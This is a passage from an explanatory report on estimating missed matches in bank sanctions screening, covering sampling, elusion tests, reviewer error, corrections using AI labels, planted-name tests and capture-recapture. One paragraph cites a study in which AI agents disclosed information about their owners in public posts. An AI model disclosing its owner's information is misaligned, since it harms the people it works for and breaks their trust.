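Another way to deal with the rarity of matches is to sample people rather than pairs of records. Binette, York and colleagues (2023) did this in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* for PatentsView, a public database of US patents that uses software to group patents by inventor. Earlier tests on benchmark data had shown nearly perfect precision and recall, but the PatentsView team was seeing lower accuracy in practice.

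In a small experiment, the usual calculation on a sample of inventors overestimated precision. It always gave more than 80%, and mostly close to 100%, when the true precision was 52%. The calculation includes only links between records in the sample. If the software wrongly merges two inventors named John Smith, the error counts only when both are in the sample. That rarely happens in a small sample, even though a database with millions of records contains many people who share a name.

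Binette and colleagues corrected for this by also counting links between a sampled inventor's records and records outside the sample. They tested the correction in a simulation that treated PatentsView's existing groups as the truth. They moved some records at random into other inventors' groups, then estimated precision and recall from samples of inventors, repeating this 100 times for each setting. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) when they moved 10% of the records.

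| Estimate | 100 inventors | 400 inventors |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, usual calculation | 19.5 points | 19.5 points |
| Precision, corrected | 4.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Recall, usual calculation | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Recall, corrected | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |

A larger sample did not make the usual precision estimate more accurate, because the estimate was biased. Recall was much less of a problem. The usual calculation came close to the true value because reviewers who gather all of an inventor's patents also gather the ones the software failed to link.

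For the real evaluation, two staff members separately reviewed the same 100 inventors. They drew the inventors by picking patent records at random, which made prolific inventors more likely to appear. For each inventor, they removed patents that didn't belong, then used PatentsView's search tools to look for missing ones. Precision was 88% and recall 95% based on one reviewer's work, and 87% and 96% based on the other's. Binette and colleagues say these estimates may be slightly optimistic because they didn't expect the staff to find every missing patent and assumed the software was right where the staff found no error.

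The 2024 study extended the sample to 400 inventors and shows how much better than it is a good system can look in a small sample. In one simulation, 1,000 people appeared twice in the data and 8,000 appeared once, and the matcher's real recall was 97%. In some runs with samples of 200 people, the sample included no missed matches, so the estimated recall was 100% with an apparent margin of error of zero. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so at least 90% of the time only with samples of 400 or more.

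These methods work at PatentsView because a randomly chosen inventor often has several patents to link. Very few bank customers are on a sanctions list, so the example bank would do better to sample entries from the list. Of the list's 15,000 entries, 100 belong to customers, so a random sample of 3,000 would include about 20 true matches, about 4 of which the system missed. If reviewers found exactly 20 matches, including 4 that the system missed, the plausible range for the false-negative rate would be about 6% to 44%, much the same as from checking 138,000 cleared customers.

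This extends Binette and colleagues' approach, which they did not test on sanctions lists, and each check would be much harder. To check one list entry, a reviewer has to use software to search a million customers. If the search tool doesn't connect Abdurrahman with Abd al-Rahman, the reviewer will conclude that the listed man is not a customer. The bank would need broad searches by name, birth date, passport number and address, and if those searches all missed some people, the result would still be a lower bound on the number of missed matches.

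*ABCD-LINK* (2025), a study of links between passages in different documents, used a more laborious method. Its human labellers had judged only links that software suggested, so it could not calculate true recall. The researchers therefore labelled every link in about a tenth of the data and found 102 links in one collection and 80 in another. At the example bank, checking a tenth of the customers would take 100,000 checks and find about 10 listed people, 2 of whom the matching system had missed.

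### Elusion tests in litigation

Lawyers face a similar problem in electronic discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A company might have millions of emails, so it uses software to pick the ones that lawyers will read. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the documents that the software did not pick. The share that turns out to be relevant is called elusion, which is the same as the false omission rate.

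A common sample size is 2,399 documents. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), this is enough to estimate elusion within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, and the number led to "an odd fixation" in the field. Two points is a reasonable margin if a tenth of the documents might be relevant. At the example bank, 2 points would be 19,900 customers, but the real number of misses is 20.

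*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors and commentators for exaggerating how precisely samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents measure recall. Such samples give only a coarse estimate, with a margin of error several times larger than advertised. They may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success. For example, if 1% of a collection is relevant, a random sample of 2,400 documents contains about 24 relevant ones. If the software found 18 of those, the recall estimate is 75%, but anything from 53% to 90% is plausible. The margin is about 20 points, although people associate a sample of this size with a margin of 2 points.

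American courts have treated these samples as evidence that a party searched reasonably. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), a federal magistrate judge in Illinois ordered sampling of the documents that keyword searches had left out. Discovery rules require only a reasonable search, so a party can comply even if it misses some relevant documents. An order the same year in a price-fixing case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, required a more demanding check. An expert had to review a mix of selected and excluded documents without knowing which were which, and the results went into an estimate of recall. A bank has less room for error than a litigant because liability for sanctions breaches is strict.

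Elusion is easily misreported as the false-negative rate. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to find posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners. People checked 361 posts that the model had cleared and found 6 disclosures, and the paper gives 6/361, or 1.7%, as the false-negative rate. This is elusion, also called the false omission rate, because it divides by the number of cleared posts checked rather than by the number of disclosures. Applied to all 34,987 cleared posts, it implies about 580 missed disclosures. If the model had correctly flagged 1,000 others, it would have missed about 580 of 1,580 disclosures, a false-negative rate of 37%.

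### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose they wrongly declare a match for 0.1% of the customers they check. A sample of 138,000 would then produce about 138 false finds alongside the three genuine ones. The bank would scale up these 141 finds to about 1,017 misses and report a false-negative rate of 93%, when the true rate is 20%.

The remedy is to have a second person examine every declared match, which takes little work because there are only 141. Some false finds may still survive, because the cases that fooled the first reviewer are difficult, such as a namesake born in the same year. If the second reviewer accepts a tenth of them, 14 false finds remain, nearly five times the number of genuine ones. Almost none would remain if the second reviewer also erred only 0.1% of the time.

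Adding reviewers won't settle these cases unless they also get more information. A customer file might contain only a name, a birth date and a nationality, and the list entry might give only a name and an approximate year. Without national ID numbers or fathers' names, a reviewer could easily confuse the two Pakistani namesakes whom OpenSanctions' matcher scored as the same person. The bank might have to ask the customer for a place of birth or an old passport number. Some cases will stay unresolved, and the bank should then calculate its estimate twice, once counting them as matches and once as non-matches. With only three genuine missed matches in the sample, a few unresolved cases could double the estimate.

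Reviewers can also overlook true matches, and rechecking the matches they find doesn't reveal the ones they missed. If they recognise only 80% of the true matches they see, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one rises from 138,000 to about 173,000. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for this by dividing the upper limit on missed matches by the lowest plausible share of true matches that reviewers recognise. If reviewers found no matches in a sample of 3,000, up to about 1,240 missed matches would then be plausible, instead of 990. The bank can measure the share that reviewers recognise by adding known matches to their queue without telling them.

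To catch overlooked matches, two people have to review every customer in the sample independently, and a third has to decide when they disagree (adjudication). If each reviewer recognises 80% of matches and they make unrelated mistakes, together they recognise 96%. If both miss the same transliterated names, the figure stays near 80%. Agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they found everything. The two staff members at PatentsView produced very similar estimates, but they used the same search tools and could have overlooked the same patents.

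### Adding cheap AI labels

A language model can judge many more customers than people can, but a raw count of its verdicts would be misleading. Suppose a model checks all 995,000 cleared customers, 20 of whom are missed matches. If it finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other customers, it reports 1,013 misses. Statisticians have two main ways to correct such a count using a smaller set of customers that people have also judged.

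The Rogan-Gladen correction comes from epidemiology, where it adjusts the results of imperfect medical tests. Let p be the share of customers the model calls matches, q₁ the share of true matches it recognises, and q₀ the share of non-matches it correctly rejects. The corrected share of true matches is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is 0.1018%, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 99.9%, so the formula gives 20 misses. But people have to estimate q₀ from a sample, and a small error in it can change the result a lot. An estimate of 99.91% gives about 131 misses, and 99.89% gives minus 91.

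Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need q₀ or q₁. It takes the model's share of matches and subtracts the average amount by which the model's verdicts exceeded the human ones in the sample. If people check 3,000 random customers, they will find about three false matches by the model. The corrected estimate is 18 misses if they find three, 350 if they find two, and minus 314 if they find four.

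Both methods need the human-checked customers to be a random sample of the population in question, so alerts that reviewers have already decided can't serve as that sample. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered estimates vary less than Rogan-Gladen ones. They also show that the prediction-powered estimate is right on average however bad the model is.

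At the example bank, though, their formulas imply that using the AI labels would make the estimate less accurate. With 3,000 human checks, the typical error of the prediction-powered estimate is about 575 misses. If the bank ignored the model and scaled up the number of misses people found, the typical error would be about 81. The prediction-powered estimate does worse because the model's false alarms outnumber the true misses by about 50 to 1, and a sample of 3,000 is too small to estimate the false alarms precisely enough to subtract them.

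A refinement called PPI++ avoids this damage by adjusting how much weight the AI labels get. Here the best weight is about 0.02, where 1 would mean relying on them fully. This reduces the estimate's variance by less than 2% compared with human checks alone, so the bank would need almost as many human checks as before. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels a study needs, which reduce to the ordinary ones when the AI labels are uninformative.

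Other papers describe more ways the correction can fail. The quality of AI labels usually varies from case to case. For example, a bank's model might be reliable on English names and poor on transliterated ones. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that adding more AI labels can make an estimate worse even when some are very good. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for testing AI systems, sets a minimum of 15 human labels because prediction-powered inference does poorly with very few. Fifteen may be enough when the outcome is common, but a random 15 of the example bank's cleared customers would have a 0.03% chance of including a miss.

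Another weakness of the Rogan-Gladen correction, noted in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), is that it assumes the model does better than random guessing. People may also be tempted to measure a model's error rates once and reuse them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested such reuse with AI judges that graded two other models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler measured each judge's quality as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Reusing error rates across the two models could make the better one look worse, with apparently high confidence.

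A bank would make the same mistake if it measured its AI reviewer's error rates on customers cleared by one matcher and applied those rates to customers cleared by a new one. Fiedler recommends reporting the quality score for each system before trusting any corrected comparison. That check is useful but not enough here, because the model in the example scores 0.9 and still gives an unusable estimate.

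The AI labels are more useful for choosing which records people should check. If reviewers check all 1,013 customers the model called matches, they find 18 real misses. This shows that the bank's false-negative rate is at least 18/98, or 18.4%, and takes less than a hundredth of the work of checking 138,000 customers. Many misses could still remain among the customers the model rejected, since finding none in a sample of 3,000 of them would again leave about 990 plausible.

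The model also needs its own candidate search to decide which list entries to compare with each customer. The 18 finds depend on the model recognising people the bank's system missed. If it used the bank's search and failed on the same spellings, it would reject nearly all of the 20 missed matches, and the reviewers would read about a thousand false alarms and find almost nothing.

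## What do tests with planted names measure?

Finding missed matches among real customers takes a lot of work because there are so few of them. A planted test avoids the search by using known matches. Bank staff take names from a sanctions list, run them through the screening system as if they belonged to customers or payment parties, and count how many it flags. The share flagged is the system's recall on those names, and a few hundred names are enough to measure it to within a few percentage points. But the result applies to the bank's real listed customers only if their names are about as hard to match as the planted ones.

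### How the test works

Testers usually prepare two sets of listed names, one copied exactly from the list and one altered. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review concerning sanctions screening* (2026), from Finland's financial supervisor, describes removing a letter, replacing a letter and changing a date of birth. CBUAE's *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021), from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, suggests imitating typing errors and missing words.

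Exact names mainly test whether the system has the whole list and can match at all, as McGlynn (2018) explained on behalf of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) in *Seminar on Thematic Review of AIs' Sanctions Screening Systems*. (The "AIs" in the title are authorised institutions, Hong Kong's term for banks.) Altered names test the matching rules and the threshold. When a system misses an exact name, the cause is often a setting nobody has reviewed for years. The FCA found systems that by default excluded one-word names and names containing digits. In others, a long name exceeded a character limit and raised no alert, or a title such as "Dr" pulled the score below the threshold.

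Many tests also include clean names, which are on no list. Without them, a system that flagged everybody would score 100%. A small set of clean names can reveal only severe over-flagging. The example bank flags about 0.5% of its unlisted customers, so 200 clean names would raise about one alert. Latvijas Banka's *Guidelines for establishing and maintaining effective sanctions screening system* (2024), from Latvia's central bank, recommends a separate run on a bank's own customers or past payments to count alerts, which measures workload but not missed matches.

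An alert should count only if it points to the right entry. Suppose a tester plants the name Abdurrahman Haddad and the system raises an alert against a different listed man, Abdul Rahim Haddad. An analyst would see that the birth dates differ and clear the alert. Latvijas Banka therefore treats a planted name as missed unless at least one of the names returned has a real link to it.

The test uses only the system's output, so it works on both AI matchers and spelling formulas. The score applies only to the version tested, so a new model or prompt requires a new test.

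### What supervisors have found

Finland's test has the best-documented design. In 2025, 17 banks and payment firms took part in FIN-FSA's review, using their own test environments, which had to mimic their live systems, including the settings in use at the time. The names came from the UN and EU lists and from Finland's national asset-freezing list. Four firms' systems detected the unaltered names poorly. On the altered names, only seven firms got good results in customer screening and five in transaction screening. FIN-FSA published neither the scores nor the level it considers good, so these counts can't be converted into a miss rate.

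The test included only nine names from the national list, and eight firms detected them poorly or not at all. Nine names are too few to measure recall, since a system that flagged all nine could still plausibly miss more than a quarter of such names. But they are enough to detect a list that a firm never loaded, because a system with 80% recall would miss all nine only about once in two million tests.

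Firms that had outsourced the maintenance of their systems scored lower on both sets. Outsourcing may not be the cause, because these firms may also be smaller or have less in-house expertise.

Hong Kong's published results are less specific. In June 2017, the HKMA tested a group of banks chosen partly by risk and payment volume. Chan (2017), in *Sanctions Screening*, reported that most banks performed as expected on exact names, results on altered names were less consistent, and a few banks fell below expectations. In March 2026, the HKMA issued a circular on a newer review. According to Clifford Chance's *International Regulatory Update* (2026), the banks' systems generally met the requirements and were operating "within industry benchmarks". The summary gives no scores.

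In 2023, Latvijas Banka tested 45 systems, four of them manual, at 22 institutions. It judged most of the automated systems effective overall, but found deficiencies at every institution.

CBUAE tested 30 institutions in September 2020. The four precise scores in its report are global benchmarks from July 2020, not the institutions' results, which each institution received in private. A benchmark of this kind is an average. AML Analytics, a company that runs screening tests for banks and regulators, publishes one every month from scores its customers submit. A bank that matches such a benchmark performs about as well as other firms that buy tests, which may or may not be good enough.

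AML Analytics' *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026* summarises two similar tests that supervisors ran outside banking. The Emirati securities regulator tested 46 systems, which did well on exact names but varied on harder ones, including names transliterated between Arabic and Latin script. Gibraltar's gambling regulator found much weaker results on altered names, and some firms missed exact ones. It also found that the same technology gave materially different results depending on how firms configured it, so a vendor's test score may not hold for its customers.

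The fullest published numbers come from South Africa, where AML Analytics tested 30 institutions for the central bank in 2014 and ran a follow-up in 2017. The company's *Thematic Review* gives the average scores. *The regulatory case for repeat Thematic Reviews*, also by AML Analytics, reports a similar pair of tests for an unnamed European regulator.

| Test | Exact names flagged | Altered names flagged |
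|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2014 | 83% | 70% |
| South Africa, 2017 | 93% | 89% |
| European regulator, 2022 | 81% | 64% |
| European regulator, 2025 | 90% | 90% |
| Global benchmark, customer screening, July 2020 | 97% | 91% |
| Global benchmark, transaction screening, July 2020 | 96% | 92% |

The South African miss rate on altered names fell from 30% to 11% in three years. Part of this drop is probably real, since the share of institutions relying on manual methods also fell, from 20% to 3%. But AML Analytics sells these tests and chose which results to publish. It gives no figures for institutions it did not test over the same period, and the altered names in 2017 may have been easier than those in 2014.

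Averages can also hide very poor systems. AML Analytics lists six banks that it tested in both 2022 and 2025. In 2022, one of them flagged every exact name but only 55% of the altered ones. Another flagged 24% of the altered names in 2022 and still only 52% in 2025.

### What the FCA's 90% counts

According to the FCA's May 2026 report, in its own tests of firms' systems, 90% of "alerts raised during testing" correctly identified the listed party for exact names, compared with 75% for slightly altered names.

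Taken literally, these figures are shares of alerts, whereas recall is a share of planted names. Suppose the FCA planted 1,000 exact names, 800 of them raised one alert each, and 720 of those alerts pointed to the right party. Then 90% of the alerts would be correct, but the systems would have found only 72% of the names.

The context suggests that the FCA meant recall. The FCA presents the 90% as evidence that firms were generally effective at identifying listed parties by their exact names. It also describes categories of names that "did not generate a successful alert", which would make sense if it calls every planted name an alert, successful or not. WilmerHale's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Review of Firms’ Sanctions Systems and Controls* (2026) takes the result to mean that firms did well on exact names and poorly on variants. AML Analytics' *FCA Sanctions Screening Findings 2026*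 (2026) repeats the wording about alerts but treats the test as one of detection. Both are commentaries on the FCA's text, so they don't settle what the FCA counted.

If the FCA's figures of 90% for exact names and 75% for altered ones are recall, the systems missed about 10% of exact names and 25% of altered ones. Confirming this would require the number of planted names that raised no alert, which the FCA hasn't published. It also hasn't published how many firms or names it tested. The figures cover the whole testing period, during which performance improved, so firms tested towards the end probably did better.

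### Weighting the score

Suppose the example bank plants 400 names, and its system flags 190 of the 200 exact ones and 115 of the 200 altered ones. The raw score is 305 out of 400, or 76%. This is the system's recall when half the names are altered, a proportion the tester chose without basing it on anything known about the bank's customers.

To estimate recall on real listed customers, the bank has to weight the two scores by how common each kind of name is among them. If w is the share whose names appear exactly as listed, then

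recall = w × 95% + (1 − w) × 57.5%

| Exact names among listed customers | Altered names | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test's own mix) | 50% | 76% |
| 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 91% |

The false-negative rate is 20% with the second mix and 9% with the third, although the system and the test results are the same. Chance matters much less, since with 200 names of each kind the margin of error on the 20% is about 3 points either way. A larger test, such as one with the 1,500 records that Latvijas Banka gives as the minimum under international good practice, would shrink that margin but not the gap between 20% and 9%.

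Testing only two kinds of name, exact and altered, may also overestimate recall. This happens if the altered names contain only minor typing errors, while real customers' names include transliterations that the system flags only 20% of the time. If 60% of the real names are exact, 20% have minor errors and 20% are difficult transliterations, recall would be 72.5%, but the formula would give 80%.

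The exact names also need care, because a list can give several names for one person. Some are weak aliases, which are so short or common that screening for them would raise many false alarms. OFAC does not expect firms to screen for them. If 40 of the 200 exact names are weak aliases that the bank has deliberately left out, even a perfect system will score about 80%. But leaving all aliases out of the test would hide faults like one Latvijas Banka describes, in which a vendor reclassified some strong aliases as weak without its client knowing.

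### How could a bank learn the real mix?

A bank can estimate the mix of exact and altered names from its own confirmed matches, but it has to correct for the matches its system missed. Suppose staff at the example bank compare its 80 true matches with the list and find that 57 customers had their names exactly as listed and 23 had altered names. Exact names make up 71% of these matches, which is too high a share because the system misses altered names more often. Dividing each count by the planted test's recall for that type of name corrects for this.

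| Kind of name | Matches found | Recall in the test | Estimated true matches | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 57 | 95% | 60 | 3 |
| Altered | 23 | 57.5% | 40 | 17 |
| Total | 80 | | 100 | 20 |

This gives the right answer here because the planted alterations were as hard to match as the real ones. If the system had found only 30% of the listed customers with altered names, the 23 it found would mean there were about 77 such customers, and the bank's recall would be about 58% rather than 80%. A kind of name that the system never finds would add nothing to the estimate, because the bank would have no confirmed matches of that kind to scale up.

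The method also needs a fair number of confirmed matches, and the FCA's figures suggest that most firms have none. A regulator could ask many banks how the name in each confirmed match appeared in the customer's file and pool the answers. It would have to correct each bank's count using that bank's test scores, since a bank whose settings accept only close matches would report few altered names.

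A bank could take customers who are not on any list and whose names were originally written in Arabic or Cyrillic script, and compare the spelling in its files with the spelling on other documents. That would show how often ordinary record-keeping changes such names, but not how often listed people deliberately disguise theirs.

For its *Thematic Review on Compliance with Screening Against UAE Local List* (2026), the Emirati central bank (CBUAE) collected about 15 million real customer records from all the banks it licenses and compared them with the country's own terrorism list. It found 15 matches. The banks had already detected all of them, though the office that issues the list had ruled two of them false. But the search kept only full names that were at least 90% similar to a listed name by edit distance, or 95% in a second search against the UN list. "Abd al-Rahman Haddad" and "Abdurrahman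 Haddad" are 80% similar, so the search would have missed a customer who used one spelling if the list used the other. Nearly every match it could find had an almost exact name, so its results don't show how many listed customers appear under altered names.

When the mix of name types is unknown, it is most defensible to report the score for each type separately. The example bank could add that its recall is between 57.5% and 95% if its listed customers' names are no harder to match than the planted ones.

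### Test environments and live systems

Supervisors' tests mostly run on a copy of the live screening system. AML Analytics sends every firm the same file of names, each firm screens the names and uploads the results, and the regulator compares them. No real customer or payment is involved, so a firm can safely test thousands of names.

The test copy has to match the live system, and Latvijas Banka lists large differences between the two among the common reasons for poor screening. Even a test on a perfect copy would miss much of what went wrong in the penalty cases. Names loaded from a file bypass the data feeds, so the test would not have found the broken feed that left a wholesale bank's transactions unscreened. It also would not have shown that Citibank's payment software added banks after screening.

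To test the whole process, the bank can plant names in its live system by creating an invented customer or sending a small payment between accounts it controls. This covers the feeds, the alert queue and the people who work through it. The bank can also record whether an alert is still unread after a week.

Planted names create considerable practical and legal problems. Staff who believe they have found a listed customer must freeze the account and report it to the authorities. CBUAE expects a report within two business days of a freeze, so somebody who knows about the test has to intercept the report before it goes out. A planted payment the system misses could reach another bank, which might freeze it. The bank also has to keep invented customers out of its official figures, including the count of true matches it sends to its regulator. Because an invented person has no passport, staff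 will probably insert the record after the identity checks, so the test skips the step where a clerk types in the name.

For these reasons a bank is likely to plant only a few names in its live system. If it planted 40 and the system flagged 32, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a plausible range of about 64% to 91%. The bank could use the test environment to measure matching precisely and a few live names to check that the rest of the process works.

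Tests with planted names don't measure how well analysts decide what to do with alerts. HKMA's *Feedback from Thematic Reviews of AIs’ Sanctions Screening Systems* (2018) explains that its 2017 review left this out, along with the quality of customer data. If a system flags 80% of listed customers and analysts wrongly clear one in ten of those true matches, only 72% of listed customers are caught.

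A bank can measure analysts' mistakes by adding known matches to their queue, as it can with reviewers of cleared records. If analysts know which cases are tests, they will take more care than usual, and the bank will underestimate their mistakes. The bank can tell them that tests happen without telling them when. The planted cases have to be rare and look ordinary. At the example bank, about one alert in 63 is a true match, so ten in one morning would reveal the test, as would a customer with no payment history. Analysts should also have their normal workload during the test. At one wholesale bank in the FCA's report, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped required escalation steps and missed links to a listed ship owner. A test without that pressure would probably not have shown this.

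### Can a bank pass and still miss people?

A firm can tune its system to the test, as it can to a reused sample of cleared records. The example bank's staff could write a rule for each of the 85 altered names that the system missed and score 100% on a rerun. They could also lower the threshold on the day of the test and raise it afterwards. In the European tests, the alterations no longer reduced the score by 2025. The firms' systems may have become good at handling altered names in general, or only the kinds of alteration that AML Analytics uses.

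To detect tuning to the test, the tester can use new names each time and include at least one kind of alteration that earlier tests left out. If the score on the familiar kinds rises from 58% to 90% while the score on the new kind stays at 58%, the bank has tuned its system to the familiar kinds. To catch a temporary change in the threshold, the tester can run the bank's real customers through the settings used in the test and compare the number of alerts with an ordinary day's. Some tuning is useful, because a rule that handles a common respelling will find real customers as well as planted ones.

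AML Analytics argues that firms keep improving when they expect the regulator to test them again, and it recommends a review every two or three years. The HKMA wrote in 2018 that testing once a year or less often gives too little assurance, though it meant banks' own tests. Frequent tests catch faults sooner but also give staff more chances to learn the test format, so the planted names have to change more often too.

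A planted test also misses ownership links, because a file of listed names leaves out unlisted companies that listed people own. AML Analytics recommends adding ownership chains to the test. The tester can invent a company, enter a listed name as its owner and see whether an alert follows. This shows whether the bank screens the owners it has on file. Latvijas Banka describes an institution that screened customers, their representatives and their ultimate owners, but not the companies in between, so it missed a listed company that held most of a customer's shares. A test with ownership chains would catch that gap, but it can't show whether the bank has recorded the right owner.

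Planted records also usually have every field filled in, unlike many real ones. CBUAE found incomplete or inaccurate customer data in earlier reviews, which is partly why it recommends altered test data. A bank can count its incomplete files directly, which it can't do for the mix of exact and altered names. If 10% of its customers have no usable birth date, it can run the planted names with and without one. If recall is 80% with a date and 50% without, the weighted recall is 77%, provided that listed customers' files are no worse than everyone else's. They may well be worse, since someone hiding an identity has a reason to leave fields blank.

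Tests with planted names also can't detect a listed customer whose alerts are hidden by a suppression rule like Bank of America's, because a planted name is new to the system and no such rule applies to it. The HKMA asks banks to document the reason for each entry on a suppression list and to review the lists regularly. A bank can also turn off the rules in its test environment, run the suppressed customers through the current sanctions list and have a second analyst read the alerts that reappear.

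## Can a second matching system reveal what the first missed?

A bank can run a second matching system over the same customers and have people review whatever it flags. Every true match that only the second system finds is one the first missed. A method called capture-recapture uses the overlap between the two sets of matches to estimate how many listed customers both systems missed. The estimate is good if the two systems miss people for unrelated reasons. If they tend to miss the same people, as AI systems often do, the estimate is too low, and the bank can't detect this from the counts.

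### Counting fish

Biologists use the method to count animals they can't see all at once. Someone nets 200 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later, a second catch of 100 fish includes 20 marked ones. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the 200 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population, which makes 1,000 fish. If n₁ is the size of the first catch, n₂ the size of the second, m the number of fish in both and N the total, then

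m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021) traces the idea to John Graunt, who used it in the 1600s to estimate the prevalence of plague in England, and to Laplace, who used it to estimate the population of France in 1802. Petersen applied it to plaice in 1896.

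At the example bank, a listed customer is "caught" when a system flags the customer and a reviewer confirms the match. The first system caught 80 listed customers. Suppose a second system catches 70, including 56 of those 80.

| | Second system found | Second system missed |
|---|---|---|
| First system found | 56 | 24 |
| First system missed | 14 | Unknown |

The estimated total is 80 × 70 / 56 = 100 listed customers, so the first system's false-negative rate is 20%. Treating the second system's 70 matches as a sample of listed customers gives the same rate, since the first system found 56 of them, or 80%. Both systems missed an estimated 24 × 14 / 56 = 6 customers.

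The formula tends to give too high a total when the catches are small, and it gives no answer at all if the overlap is zero. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the example bank this gives 99.9, so the correction hardly matters. But if two searches at a small bank found 5 and 4 listed customers, with only one in common, the original formula would give 20 and Chapman's would give 14. Chance also makes the example bank's estimates uncertain. With 95% confidence, the total is between about 96 and 111, and the false-negative rate is between 16% and 28%.

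That range is much narrower than reviewers could get by checking 138,000 cleared customers, and it takes much less work. If 4,000 of the second system's 5,000 alerts concerned customers the first system had cleared, reading those 4,000 at ten minutes each would take about 670 hours instead of 23,000. The saving depends on several assumptions that random sampling doesn't require.

### What the formula assumes

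The population has to be closed, meaning that nobody joins or leaves it between the two searches. Suppose the second system runs six months after the first, and in the meantime governments add 10 of the bank's customers to their sanctions lists. If the second system finds 7 of those, it has 77 matches, of which the first system found 56. The estimated false-negative rate is then 27%, although the first system could not have found those 7. The bank can avoid this by running both systems on the same copy of its customer file and the same day's sanctions lists.

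Everyone counted must also really be on the list. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5 customers as matches whom only the second system flagged, the estimated false-negative rate rises from 20% to 25%. The bank also has to recognise when both systems have found the same person, which is easy if both use the same customer numbers but harder if the second search uses another organisation's records.

At least one of the searches has to be equally likely to find every listed customer. Suppose 60 of the example bank's 100 listed customers have names that are easy to match and 40 have difficult ones:

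| | First system found | Second system found | Both found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy names | 60 | 54 | 54 | 60 |
| 40 difficult names | 20 | 16 | 8 | 40 |
| All 100 together | 80 | 70 | 62 | 90 |

Within each group, the systems work independently and the formula gives the right total. But both do better on easy names, so their matches overlap more than by chance. If the bank pools the groups, it estimates 90 listed customers and a false-negative rate of 11%. If the second system had found 70% of each group, the overlap would have been 56 and the estimate would have been right, even though the first system still did much better on easy names.

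Finally, the searches must be independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. If they aren't, the estimate can be too high or too low. Das and colleagues imagine two equally populous regions, A and B. One list includes 90% of the people in A and 10% of those in B, and the other does the reverse. With 1,000 people, each list has 500 names, but only 90 people are on both, so the formula gives about 2,780. Two matching systems would have this problem if one was good at Arabic names and poor at Russian ones and the other was the opposite. Matching systems more often share their weaknesses, which makes the estimate too low.

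### When both systems miss the same people

Suppose the second system at the example bank still finds 70 listed customers, but 66 of them are among the first system's 80. The estimated total is 80 × 70 / 66, or about 85, and the first system's false-negative rate appears to be 5.7%. The real total is still 100 and the real rate 20%. There are 16 listed customers that neither system found, but the formula gives about 1. The 95% range for the total, 84 to 93, does not include the true value.

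The bank cannot tell from the two searches whether the systems share many of their misses. It has three counts (66 customers found by both systems, 14 found only by the first and 4 found only by the second) but four unknowns: the total number of matching customers, each system's recall and how strongly the systems' misses are correlated. The counts fit a total of 85 with independent systems as well as they fit a total of 100 with systems that share many of their misses. More customers would narrow the range around 85 but would not move it towards 100.

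Two systems can miss the same matches for many reasons. If both AI matchers receive their pairs from the same candidate search, neither can find the 5 listed customers whom the search dropped. Even if the matchers were otherwise independent, the estimated total would be about 95 and the first system's estimated false-negative rate would be 15.8%, which is the rate for its matcher alone. Two systems with separate searches may still use list data from the same supplier, so both would lack any alias the supplier left out. Both also read the same customer file, so if a clerk entered a placeholder for the birth date, neither can use the real date.

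A bank that wants a low estimate of its false-negative rate can get one by choosing a second system that resembles the first. If the second system is an exact copy, both find the same matches and the estimate is zero.

### How often do language models err together?

Matching systems increasingly use language models, and researchers have measured how often these models fail on the same cases. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) compared two record matchers on 2,194 pairs of product listings from two online shops, half of them true matches. One matcher was a simple rule that counted shared words, and the other was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each missed 9% to 10% of the true matches. Although they work very differently, both got 41 of the same pairs wrong.

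The study's precision and recall figures imply that about 40 of those 41 were true matches that both matchers had missed. Capture-recapture would have estimated about 4, putting the language model's miss rate at 6.6% when it was actually 9.8%. These results are for product names and may not hold for people's names, but the two matchers had no list supplier or training in common. They presumably missed the same matches because some pairs contained little information for any matcher to use.

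Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

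Other studies use language models as judges and calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If a panel has n judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, its effective size is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

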